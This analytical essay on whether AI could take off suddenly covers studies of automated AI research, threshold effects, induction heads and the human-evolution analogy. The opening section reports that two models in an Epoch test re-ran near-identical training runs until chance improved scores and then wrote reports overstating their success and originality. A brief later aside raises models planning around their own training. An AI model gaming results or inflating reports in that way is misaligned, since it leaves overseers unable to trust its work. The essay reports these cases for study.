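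One way to study recursive self-improvement is to test whether AI can invent a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours of chip time each, without internet access, and instructed them to develop a new method for improving an already trained model. It compared the results with a method humans had recently invented, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

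Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from existing methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote reports that overstated how successful and original their work was. Newer models that probably remembered the human paper did better but still did not match it.

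This is a real failure, but the comparison was demanding. Epoch picked a human method already known to work, and most human research projects produce nothing as good. A group of human experts given the same 3,000 hours might also have failed, and one test case can't show how often either would succeed.

Jaffe and Sherburn did compare models with people under the same conditions, on a narrower skill. In each of their eight tasks, the model described experiments, read the results and decided what to try next, while a second AI wrote the code. They recruited 24 experts to do the same job with the same coding AI, and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task. If the human needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier would be 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15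 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Most people and most strong models combined known techniques. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, so the result doesn't show that the experts in Epoch's test had a creative ability the models lacked.

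Fable 5.1 showed a clearer weakness in handling chance. The best human experts measured how much scores varied between identical runs and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, but Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Models in both studies had this problem, which matters for a self-improvement loop because a system that mistakes luck for progress will build its next round on gains that don't exist. The tasks also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, although four tasks were too few for a statistically significant result.

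The study's most interesting finding for the theory of takeoff is a break in December 2025. Before then, the best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months, and since then it has doubled every three. Recursive self-improvement could explain this, with AI-assisted research producing better models faster. One test is to compare the multiplier with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. If models were only improving faster, each point gained on the index should add roughly as much research skill as before. Instead, the multiplier doubled every 15.7 points before the break and every 4.6 points after it. These figures imply that the index itself rose only about 1.4 times as fast after the break.

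This looks more like the threshold model than the self-improvement model, because a modest rise in general ability brought a large rise in a particular skill. However, the threshold theory requires large rises in many skills, and this is only one. The models' final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months with no break in the trend. Whatever changed in December 2025 made models much quicker at reaching a good result without a matching jump in the quality of their results.

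Evidence from inside Anthropic points more towards a self-improvement loop. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

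*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling the overall rate of progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If each supplied half of the old growth and computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple economic model that gives them equal weight, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much labour.

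Under a range of assumptions, Cotra got four to nine times, then raised her rough estimate to ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. But the result is very sensitive to the starting number. With 1.4 instead of 2, the same arithmetic gives a little over three times.

Cotra warned that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One measured doubling can't show whether it compounds, because progress doubles in speed at first either way. Suppose that AI becomes useful for research when it crosses the threshold in the toy model, and that its contribution then stays fixed, so that dA/dt = 1 + s. Progress doubles in speed around A = 10 and stays at the new speed. A runaway requires the AI's contribution to keep growing as A grows, fast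 enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

A further doubling in less time would favour the runaway, while a constant pace over the next year or two would favour a one-off gain. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities in question were also becoming harder to measure, so the two may become harder to tell apart.

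## How a system could become general quickly

A threshold effect is an abrupt change in results caused by a smooth change in an input. The threshold argument is compatible with developers improving their systems at a steady pace, so it depends on such an effect occurring somewhere between ordinary AI progress and general competence.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with nuclear fission in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Adding uranium to a pile smoothly raises k, the multiplication factor that Yudkowsky borrowed in 2013 to describe self-improvement. The atoms behave the same way just below k = 1 as just above it, but the reaction dies out below 1 and can run away above it.

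### Chain reactions and long tasks

One neutron leads on average to k neutrons, those lead to k², and so on. When k is below 1, the expected total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99, so raising k by 10% makes the total ten times as large. In *Effect Of Reactivity Changes On Subcritical Multiplication*, from a US Department of Energy handbook, a source of 1,000 neutrons a second produces a level of 2,500 a second at k = 0.6 and 71,400 at k = 0.986.

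When k is above 1, the expected total number of neutrons in a chain is infinite, although any single chain can still die out by chance. If each neutron has a 55 percent chance of producing two more and otherwise produces none, k is 1.1, but a chain that starts from one neutron dies out about 82 percent of the time. A pile with a steady supply of neutrons will soon start a chain that survives.

The approach to this threshold is easy to track. One divided by the total is 1 − k, which falls in a straight line to zero as k rises to 1, and Manhattan Project physicists used such measurements to estimate critical masses. They knew what to measure and which value marked the threshold, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody knows either for general intelligence.

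A task that needs many correct steps in a row also has a threshold. If a system gets each step right with probability p and can't repair mistakes, it completes t steps with probability p^t:

| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | On 100 steps | On 1,000 steps | Length with even odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | about 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | about 69 steps |
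| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | about 693 steps |

The last column uses a formula from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing the whole task falls to s at a length of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Someone who tests only single steps would see reliability rise from 99 to 99.9 percent and might conclude that progress had stalled, even though the system could now do tasks ten times as long.

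Sinha and colleagues tried this on a task that needs almost no thought. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then showed it one word per turn and had it keep a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Models that reasoned before answering completed many more steps. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 in one reply, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432.

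The formula is a rough guide to real work. Models without a reasoning phase made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, so their reliability fell as the task went on. But many systems can notice an error and try again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a task doesn't have a fixed number of steps. Length still matters for newer models. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test of writing code for working 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's scores fell to roughly a fifth of their starting level by 13 steps on one set of tasks, though they fell much less when the model ran inside OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

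The effect is also less abrupt than it looks in the table. To go from 10 to 90 percent success on a 100-step task, a system has to raise its reliability on each step from 97.7 to 99.9 percent, which cuts its error rate by a factor of about 22. If the error rate halved every year, that would take more than four years. The system would also master short tasks well before long ones. It would become competent at many important tasks suddenly only if they were about equally long, or if something cut the errors on all of them at once.

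In both examples the parts stay the same and only the outcome changes. In *takes on takeoff*, Leo Gao distinguishes this from a case where a different kind of thinking suddenly starts to work at scale. When the internals barely change, Gao expects some alignment methods to break but thinks others might rely on features that remain after the jump.

### A common core of reasoning

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that general intelligence has something like a single core, which is one good way to form beliefs from evidence and to choose actions that bring about a result. The same method would work in physics, business and war. Training on enough varied problems would tend to produce it, because bad reasoning leads to wrong predictions and gradient descent corrects those.

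This core is whatever separates humans from chimpanzees, not the g-factor that psychologists infer from IQ tests. The wiki entry *general intelligence* draws an analogy to building the first aeroplane. The builder needs to know how birds stay up at all, and knowing why one pigeon flies better than another doesn't help.

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Thane Ruthenis argued for a particularly strong version, in which a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. Ruthenis compares this to Turing-completeness, a requirement that is easy for a programming language to meet. A language that meets it can express any computation a computer can carry out, while one that falls just short cannot. Ruthenis thinks that people can likewise form a concept of anything mathematics can describe. They also group simple things into new objects with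 their own rules, as when they treat a mass of traders as a market. The world has too many such objects for a mind to store them all in advance, so a capable mind must be able to work out new ones.

If this is right, skills in unrelated fields should improve together once the core forms. The improvement could be very abrupt, but Ruthenis expects the internal change to come slightly before the visible one. A new core might control little of the system at first, so developers could easily miss it. Ruthenis also describes an "agency overhang" in the language models of 2023, which had absorbed a huge stock of human concepts but were not, in Ruthenis's view, generally intelligent. A core that formed inside such a model could use all of those concepts and might become superhuman within a few training steps.

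The main objection is that there is no single core. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, defends the view that general intelligence is just the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and that no single number captures it. An AI can be superhuman in one field and subhuman in another, and can mix real insight with mistakes that few people would make. Such a profile would be odd if all its abilities came from one method. Ruthenis could answer that these systems don't have the core yet, but that makes the claim hard to test. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before a certain date and see whether it makes later discoveries. It might make discoveries from the next few years just by combining known ideas from distant fields, though, and most people would also fail to make discoveries from eighty years later.

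The comparison with Turing-completeness has a weakness, because Turing-completeness concerns what a system could compute with unlimited time and memory. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, is Turing-complete but too slow and awkward for most practical computing. Generality could likewise be all or nothing in principle without causing a jump in practical ability, if a system that barely qualifies is slow and clumsy and improves gradually.

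### Learning outside training

A system could also become general by learning while in use, as Soares expects, much as humans gained abilities faster through culture than through genetic evolution. An AI might keep notes and search for the prompts that work best on itself. It might also read an explanation of how to reason step by step in some field, and from then on do a week's worth of thinking with the computing power it used to need for a day's worth.

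The growth would be abrupt if each thing the system learned made several others easier to learn. Otherwise the system would improve gradually, as a new employee does with experience.

Skills that a system teaches itself are likely to improve unevenly, though, because the system has to tell good results from bad, and that is harder in some fields than in others. As Byrnes notes, software can judge a chess game or a formal proof perfectly, but nothing comparable exists for military strategy or macroeconomics. An AI that relied on such software could get very far ahead in mathematics and stay mediocre at running a business.

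The simplest learning of this kind happens within a single prompt. A language model that reads "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" can continue with "Cairo", although its weights have not changed and nobody told it the task. Researchers call this in-context learning, and they have seen one form of it appear suddenly during training.

### Induction heads

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that together continue repeated patterns. One head records, at each token, which token came before it. The other, the induction head, uses those records to find an earlier place where the current token occurred, and raises the probability of whatever followed it there. In the first paragraph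 of *Harry Potter*, this helps a model finish the name "Dursleys" after the name has already appeared. It also makes "Mrs Potter" harder to predict, because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before. The rule works for any tokens, even random ones, so it is far more general than a memorised phrase.

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed while this difference was rising.

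One-layer models, which can't combine two heads in this way, showed no jump until Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that a single head could do the same thing. In the smallest models, removing the induction heads also removed almost all in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, and some of it came from only 15 snapshots of the training run.

Later work helps explain why the change is so sudden. Singh, Moskovitz, Hill and colleagues identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces an induction head, in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small model with 19 adjustable quantities, three of which drive the drop in loss and together make up the head. If each part is of little use without the others, steady progress on all of them becomes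 visible only when they are nearly complete.

The training data does not change suddenly either. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the most helpful texts are spread evenly through training and that the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95 percent of the samples in the critical period.

Although the change is abrupt, researchers can predict it quite well. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for N, the number of training tokens at which the heads appear:

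N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

Here B is the number of texts the model processes before each update of its weights, and C is the number of tokens in each text. For 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, N is roughly 46 million. The predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference in the range from 50 million to 7 billion weights. But the researchers derived this formula from observing many models go through the change. Nobody has observed a series of AI systems crossing a generality threshold, so nobody can fit a similar formula for that threshold.

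It is less clear that the jump brought a broad ability to learn. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled various heads in 12 models and found that learning a task from examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task, rather than on induction heads. In models above a billion weights, disabling induction heads did little more harm than disabling random ones, as long as the function-vector heads were left intact. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, so copying might still have been a necessary first stage.

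Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a model with a billion weights but ignored its loss on every token it could have predicted by copying, about 32 percent of the total. The sudden change disappeared, and the model's accuracy at repeating random sequences fell by 66 percent. Yet it learned tasks like the one with capital cities at about the same time as an ordinary model, and its accuracy on 34 of them averaged 19.5 percent, compared with 20.6 percent for the ordinary model.

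Not all the induction heads that form early in training last. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) compared the induction heads that three models had early in training with those they had at the end, and the two sets overlapped by only about a third.

Induction heads are good evidence that steady training can suddenly produce a working mechanism once its last part is in place. But they are weak evidence for a sudden rise in generality, because the jump was mostly in copying, and more flexible learning could develop without it.

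### One missing skill

A capability overhang is ability that a system already has but can't use because something else is missing. Suppose a job requires six skills to all work. The system is 90 percent reliable at five of them, but the sixth, long-term memory, works only 10 percent of the time, so it completes the job about 6 percent of the time. If its memory becomes as reliable as the other skills, it completes the job about 53 percent of the time. It also gets better at every other job for which memory was the weak point.

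Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the missing piece might be long-term memory, continuous learning, or a mix of factors that each have to be good enough. They think a company that found the last piece might leave its competitors behind. Another candidate is situational awareness, which means that a system knows it is an AI and knows how its developers train and use it. With that knowledge, a system that could already plan well might start making plans about its own training and deployment.

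This mechanism could be the most abrupt, since the missing piece might arrive in a software update or even a prompt. Developers can also check for it in advance, because before the jump the system should do well on separate tests of nearly every skill a job requires and still fail at the job.

However, developers tend to fix bottlenecks gradually. In the example, success rises in proportion to the reliability of memory, so a crude fix that raises memory's reliability from 10 to 20 percent raises the success rate for the whole job from 6 to 12 percent. Companies have good reason to try crude fixes early when a weakness holds back many profitable tasks. A commenter on Richard Ngo's post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* thought it likely that simple changes had made our ancestors much better at accumulating culture. The commenter argued that the question for AI is whether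 developers would miss such changes. They seem unlikely to miss improvements to memory, which is plainly useful. They could more plausibly miss changes that improve situational awareness, which few customers ask for and which a model could pick up as a by-product of reading about AI.

### Generating, selecting and accumulating ideas

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes is more specific about what a system needs. To make open-ended progress, it must generate new ideas, select the good ones, and accumulate them so that later ideas can build on earlier ones. His example is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, though nobody has given them any new data.

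Byrnes does not use the chain-reaction formula, but it shows why a small improvement in one ingredient might matter so much. Suppose each good idea suggests three new ones, the system correctly picks out half of those as good, and it keeps 60 percent of the good ones in a form it can build on. Then k = 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and each starting idea leads to ten ideas, including itself, before progress stops. If the system keeps 70 percent, k is 1.05 and progress need not stop. But good ideas may get harder to find, which would lower k again.

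Byrnes developed this account partly in reply to Quintin Pope, who rejects the sharp left turn. Pope argued that humans pass on far more information than other animals do, and that language models already share this advantage, so no similar jump lies ahead. Byrnes answered that this explains only how ideas are generated and shared. A group of AIs that couldn't select the good ideas would accumulate nonsense. The models that made more mistakes after seeing their own errors had this problem on a small scale.

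Pope also expected an AI's progress to depend on how fast it could gather new data. Byrnes thinks this leaves out what he calls discernment, the ability to judge whether an idea makes sense before anyone tests it. Some scientists make far more lasting progress per experiment than others because they are better at deciding what to test and interpreting the results. Discernment can also improve with practice in fields where nobody can check the answers, so an AI that had it would be less confined to fields with perfect feedback.

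In January 2025 Byrnes thought publicly available models lacked the full combination. A model that noticed a mistake could correct it for the rest of a conversation, but the correction did not carry over to the next one. He added that this might soon change.

All three ingredients come in degrees, and people can supply whatever an AI lacks. A scientist who picks the best of a model's suggestions and publishes the results does the selecting and accumulating. Together, the scientist and the model already have everything on Byrnes's list, so AI would take over an existing process bit by bit instead of starting a new one. Even a gradual handover could end abruptly, though, if people are the slow part. If AI does a share f of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace, the team works 1/(1 − f) times as fast as before. It works ten times as fast when AI does 90 percent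 of the work, and a hundred times as fast at 99 percent.

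## Human evolution as the model case of a sudden jump

Soares and Yudkowsky's main evidence for a generality threshold is the human species. Natural selection was the outer optimizer both before and after the human line split from the chimpanzee line about seven million years ago, and it kept favouring inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, both directly and through relatives. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that human brains are three or four times larger than chimpanzee brains but look very similar inside, with no extra "engineering" module. The growth came in small steps, yet humans can fly and have walked on the Moon, although natural selection never favoured either ability in their ancestors.

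In a 2021 written exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that building the first nuclear plant took physics, chemistry and metallurgy, none of which mattered to early humans. The brain that managed it had evolved for chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people. Natural selection works by adding genes, and not very many of them. Yudkowsky inferred that if adding a modest number to an ape opened up so many new fields, then some small changes to a mind's design bring a great deal of competence. AI developers also make small changes to their designs, so they might come across such a change.

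Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the number of neurons grew roughly fourfold from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but the first increase changed little and the second led to spaceships. He also makes a comparison he calls very forced, between evolutionary time and the history of AI. The seven million years of human evolution are 1.4 percent of the 500 million years since complex animals spread, and the same share of AI history, counted from the mid-1950s, is about one year.

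### A scaled-up primate brain

The evidence supports the claim about brains fairly well. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues developed a quick way to count the cells in a whole brain and have used it on many species. According to *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, the human brain fits every scaling rule they have found for primates. It has the mass one would expect for its number of neurons. Its ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, to neurons elsewhere is also normal for a primate and is not the highest.

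The total number of neurons stands out. The table combines whole-brain counts from *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, cortex counts for apes and humans from Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region*, and an elephant count from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014).

| Species | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
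|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

An elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. So a large brain is not enough for human-level intelligence, and the location of the neurons seems to matter. Humans have about two and a half times as many neurons in the cortex as chimpanzees do.

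Biologists disagree about how much the organization of the human brain differs from that of other apes. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that humans have a more developed prefrontal cortex, the region most involved in planning. Herculano-Houzel's team found that this region holds the same share of neurons in other primates as in humans, while *A Brain for Speech* treats the question as unsettled. Cell counts also don't show changes in wiring, so the totals in the table would be the same even if a small rewiring made language possible.

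The neuron counts are compatible with both explanations, but the two have different implications for AI. If size alone carried humans over a threshold, an AI developer could cross one by training a larger model of the same kind. If a change in wiring was responsible, somebody would have to find the equivalent change in design, and more computing power might not help.

Brain growth may also have depended on technology. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that great apes can't feed many more neurons than they have, and that human ancestors got past this limit. Cooking is an obvious candidate for how they did so, since it makes food easier to digest. If so, better techniques fed larger brains, which produced better techniques. Human evolution would then look more like the feedback loop Yudkowsky described in 2008 than like a steady input crossing a threshold.

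### The delay between brains and technology

The change was fast by evolutionary standards, but technology took a very long time to follow anatomy:

| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| First flaked stone tools | 3.2 to 3.9 million years ago |
| Stone tools become much more complex | 600,000 years ago |
| *Homo sapiens* appears | 300,000 years ago |
| Farming begins | 12,000 years ago |
| Writing begins | 5,000 to 6,000 years ago |
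| People walk on the Moon | 1969 |

The first row comes from statistical estimates in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, which vary depending on whether one disputed early site is included. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) looked for gaps in the dates of early African sites and found none long enough to suggest that toolmakers ever lost the skill and had to reinvent it. Early humans apparently taught or copied toolmaking for a very long time while making little progress.

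Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, found that stone tools stayed simple until about 600,000 years ago. They interpret the later rise in complexity as the beginning of cumulative culture, in which each generation improves on what it learned until people can make things nobody could invent alone in one lifetime. Tools are only one sign of culture, and wood and hide rarely survive, but the date fits other evidence. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) mentions hearths, log structures and stone blades fixed to handles from the same broad period, and suggests that cumulative culture may be older than the split between Neanderthals and modern humans. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* gives a wider range, from 750,000 to 125,000 years ago, and argues that people could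 hardly have learned to glue a blade to a handle just by watching.

Getting from apes to spaceflight took at least two changes. Humans first evolved a brain that could sustain cumulative culture, which led to rockets hundreds of thousands of years later. *Homo sapiens* spent about 96 percent of its existence without farming. People 100,000 years ago had much the same anatomy and intelligence as people today, but they could not have reached the Moon.

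Human power over the environment grew mostly after the brain had stopped changing much. David Chapman, quoted in a comment on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, goes further and says that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. That seems too strong, because hunter-gatherers had clothes, fire and projectile weapons, and they settled most of the world's land before anyone farmed.

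Yudkowsky's account allows for this. He said that the later stages needed additional "cognitive tech" that did not require new brains, and so could arrive very fast by evolutionary standards. An AI might get through the equivalent stage much faster, since it can work quickly and copy itself. That is a reasonable answer, but it means that crossing the threshold gave humans the ability to accumulate skills, not the skills themselves. How long an AI would take to become dangerous after crossing such a threshold would depend on how fast it accumulates skills, and the history of the human brain provides very little evidence about that.

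### Culture as a one-time gain

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson attributed human success to culture. On this view, the genetic changes that mattered were the ones that let people copy and share what others had worked out. A species makes that gain once, and developers of language models can't expect the same gain because their systems start from a vast body of human writing.

Some evidence from psychology supports Hanson. In tests, chimpanzees come close to young children at remembering things and understanding simple physical problems, but they do much worse at learning from others. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes a longer case in his book *The Secret of Our Success*, which a commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* summarises. European explorers often died in places where local people lived comfortably, because intelligence was no substitute for knowing how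 to find and prepare the food. Some isolated societies lost the ability to build boats when their populations fell too low.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. They say in their supplement that language and science may not work as thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of both from the beginning. They answer that another missing piece, such as long-term memory, might play the same role. This keeps a threshold possible but weakens the analogy, because if AI lacks something humans always had, the human case is no longer an example of the change they predict.

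A better reply to Hanson is that the gains from culture are not over. Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, imagines someone who designed early humans, left them alone for 100,000 years and came back amazed. He is confident that after another 100,000 years the designer would be even more amazed. The change from having no science to having some happened once, but science keeps producing new abilities. An AI that could do everything culture does, but faster, could leave people behind without a second one-time gain of the same kind. But it would be speeding up a known process, so it would be less surprising than the first humans were.

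Hanson also has to explain why no other species made such a beneficial change. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes work by Denton and colleagues, who suggest that there are several separate barriers to accumulating culture. If a species must clear all of them before it benefits from culture, the gain would come suddenly when it clears the last one. This would also be a threshold, but in the conditions for culture rather than in raw intelligence.

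### What natural selection was selecting for

Christiano's reply, in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, has been the most influential. Richard Ngo quotes it at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that chimpanzee evolution was hardly selecting for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. It selected for the skills useful in chimpanzee life, which overlap only slightly with those abilities. It is therefore unsurprising that a few simple changes could make a chimpanzee-like animal far better at them.

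Christiano gives two reasons why natural selection had not favoured such a valuable trait. Selection doesn't favour a trait because it will be useful to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on their knowledge, although the group gains a lot. AI companies, by contrast, want useful systems and measure usefulness all the time, so if a simple change made their product ten times better, they would probably find it early, in a crude form. Christiano therefore expects the usefulness of AI to rise fairly smoothly.

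Alexander compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When the chief executive sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. The jump is real, but it reflects the executive's delay more than the difficulty of selling. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind researcher, gave an example from his own education in the comments under *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Someone who studies physics for years and then turns to abstract algebra will learn it unusually fast. A graph of their algebra ability would show a sharp jump even though their general progress had been steady, because they had not been trying to learn algebra before.

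Ngo thought Christiano's argument was plausible but far from conclusive, partly because he was unsure whether culture would have been useful to chimpanzees at all. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill reaches 1/(1 − p) people on average. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the average from 10 people to 20. If culture becomes valuable only when copying is already very accurate, evolution did not miss an earlier benefit. The benefit itself rises steeply, and AI developers could encounter a similar rise. A commenter objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Apes might be able to pass on fishing long before they can pass on house building, so the number of skills a group keeps could still grow gradually.

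Ngo gave rough odds of 40 percent that animals lack advanced culture mainly because it would not be useful to them, 45 percent that it would be useful but selection doesn't favour it directly, and 15 percent that it is too complex for them to evolve. Only the second option fits Christiano's account well. One argument for that option is that language needs both a speaker and a listener, so the first animal with a talent for language gets no benefit. Ngo noted that altruistic behaviour faces similar obstacles and has evolved anyway, often starting among relatives.

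Ngo also doubts that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems, giving this only a 30 percent chance. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Ngo suspected that someone who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for a chimpanzee. Developers may also be unable to train for the trait they want. They might reward whatever is easy to measure and get general ability as a side effect, in which case their training would resemble natural selection more than Christiano allows.

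Shah replied that Ngo had misread the argument, which does not require developers to be clever. Even a clumsy process that selects for useful AI should improve usefulness step by step. To refute the argument, Ngo would have to show that developers are *not* selecting for general ability. By 2026 that would be hard, since companies constantly test for it and customers pay for it. Ngo's point about measurement still partly holds for abilities nobody asks for, such as deceiving evaluators.

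Yudkowsky conceded to Christiano that generality should rise along a somewhat different curve when somebody is aiming for it. He said that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, was in a sense more general than an animal at a similar stage, though in a shallow way. But he accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance by reasoning that because evolution was different, the human case doesn't apply and progress must be smooth. No other primate can drive a car, even with ten times as many accidents as people have. Whatever natural selection was optimizing for, the existence of humans shows that a modest change to an ape can produce very wide competence.

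Yudkowsky and Christiano seem right about different things. Yudkowsky establishes that such a change exists. Christiano's point is about what happens on the way to it, which human history can't settle because nobody has ever bred apes for engineering. If someone had, the breeders might have produced a long series of mediocre engineers first. Alexander concluded that people shouldn't put too much weight on the chimpanzee comparison. He also noticed that Yudkowsky keeps coming back to it, despite saying that people should reason about mechanisms instead of trading analogies.

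### Pope on the learning that died with each generation

Pope offers a more specific explanation in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023). Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Only their genes reach the next generation, and natural selection changes those very slowly. Culture let each human generation pass on some of what it had learned. Pope argues that this alone made human progress accelerate sharply, without any sudden improvement in how well individual brains worked.

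His arithmetic starts with a guess that a brain makes two updates a second, where an update is one small adjustment from experience. A generation lasts 20 years:

2 per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates

Evolution makes one update in that time. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what a person learns, then

1.2 billion × 1/10,000 ≈ 120,000

which Pope rounds to a speed-up of about 100,000. He considers this conservative, because a brain's learning method is probably better than natural selection and each of its updates should be worth more.

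Nobody knows how many updates a brain makes or how to compare one with a generation of natural selection, so the figure is an order of magnitude at best. But the conclusion holds even if the guesses are far off. If culture kept one part in a million, it would still be about 1,200 times as fast as evolution, and the two would be equally fast at about one part in a billion.

That robustness is also a problem, because many animals have traditions that last for generations. They must pass on more than one part in a billion, so on this arithmetic their cultures should have overtaken their genes long ago. But according to *The transition from animal to human culture*, animal traditions generally spread and persist without improving or becoming more complex. Early toolmakers passed on their skills for well over two million years before their tools changed much. The amount of knowledge that survives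 therefore can't be the whole explanation, and something must also lead later generations to build on what they inherit.

Pope's second step is to argue that AI developers have no such waste to recover. To reproduce the human jump by the same mechanism, a developer would have to create an inner learner, give it billions of times as much computing power as the outer process, leave it unsupervised, and then delete it after each small adjustment to the outer process. Even a developer who cared only about capability wouldn't do this, because the best known way to spend a fixed computing budget is on one large training run. Developers try out designs first, but mostly on small models. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

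Companies do often train a new model from scratch and discard the work that went into the old one. Pope answers that each leading model uses so much more computing power than the last that recovering the old work would add little. If each uses ten times as much as its predecessor, for example, then all the earlier models together used

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

or about 11 percent as much as the newest one. Saving every bit of that would be a modest improvement, and nothing like a factor of 100,000.

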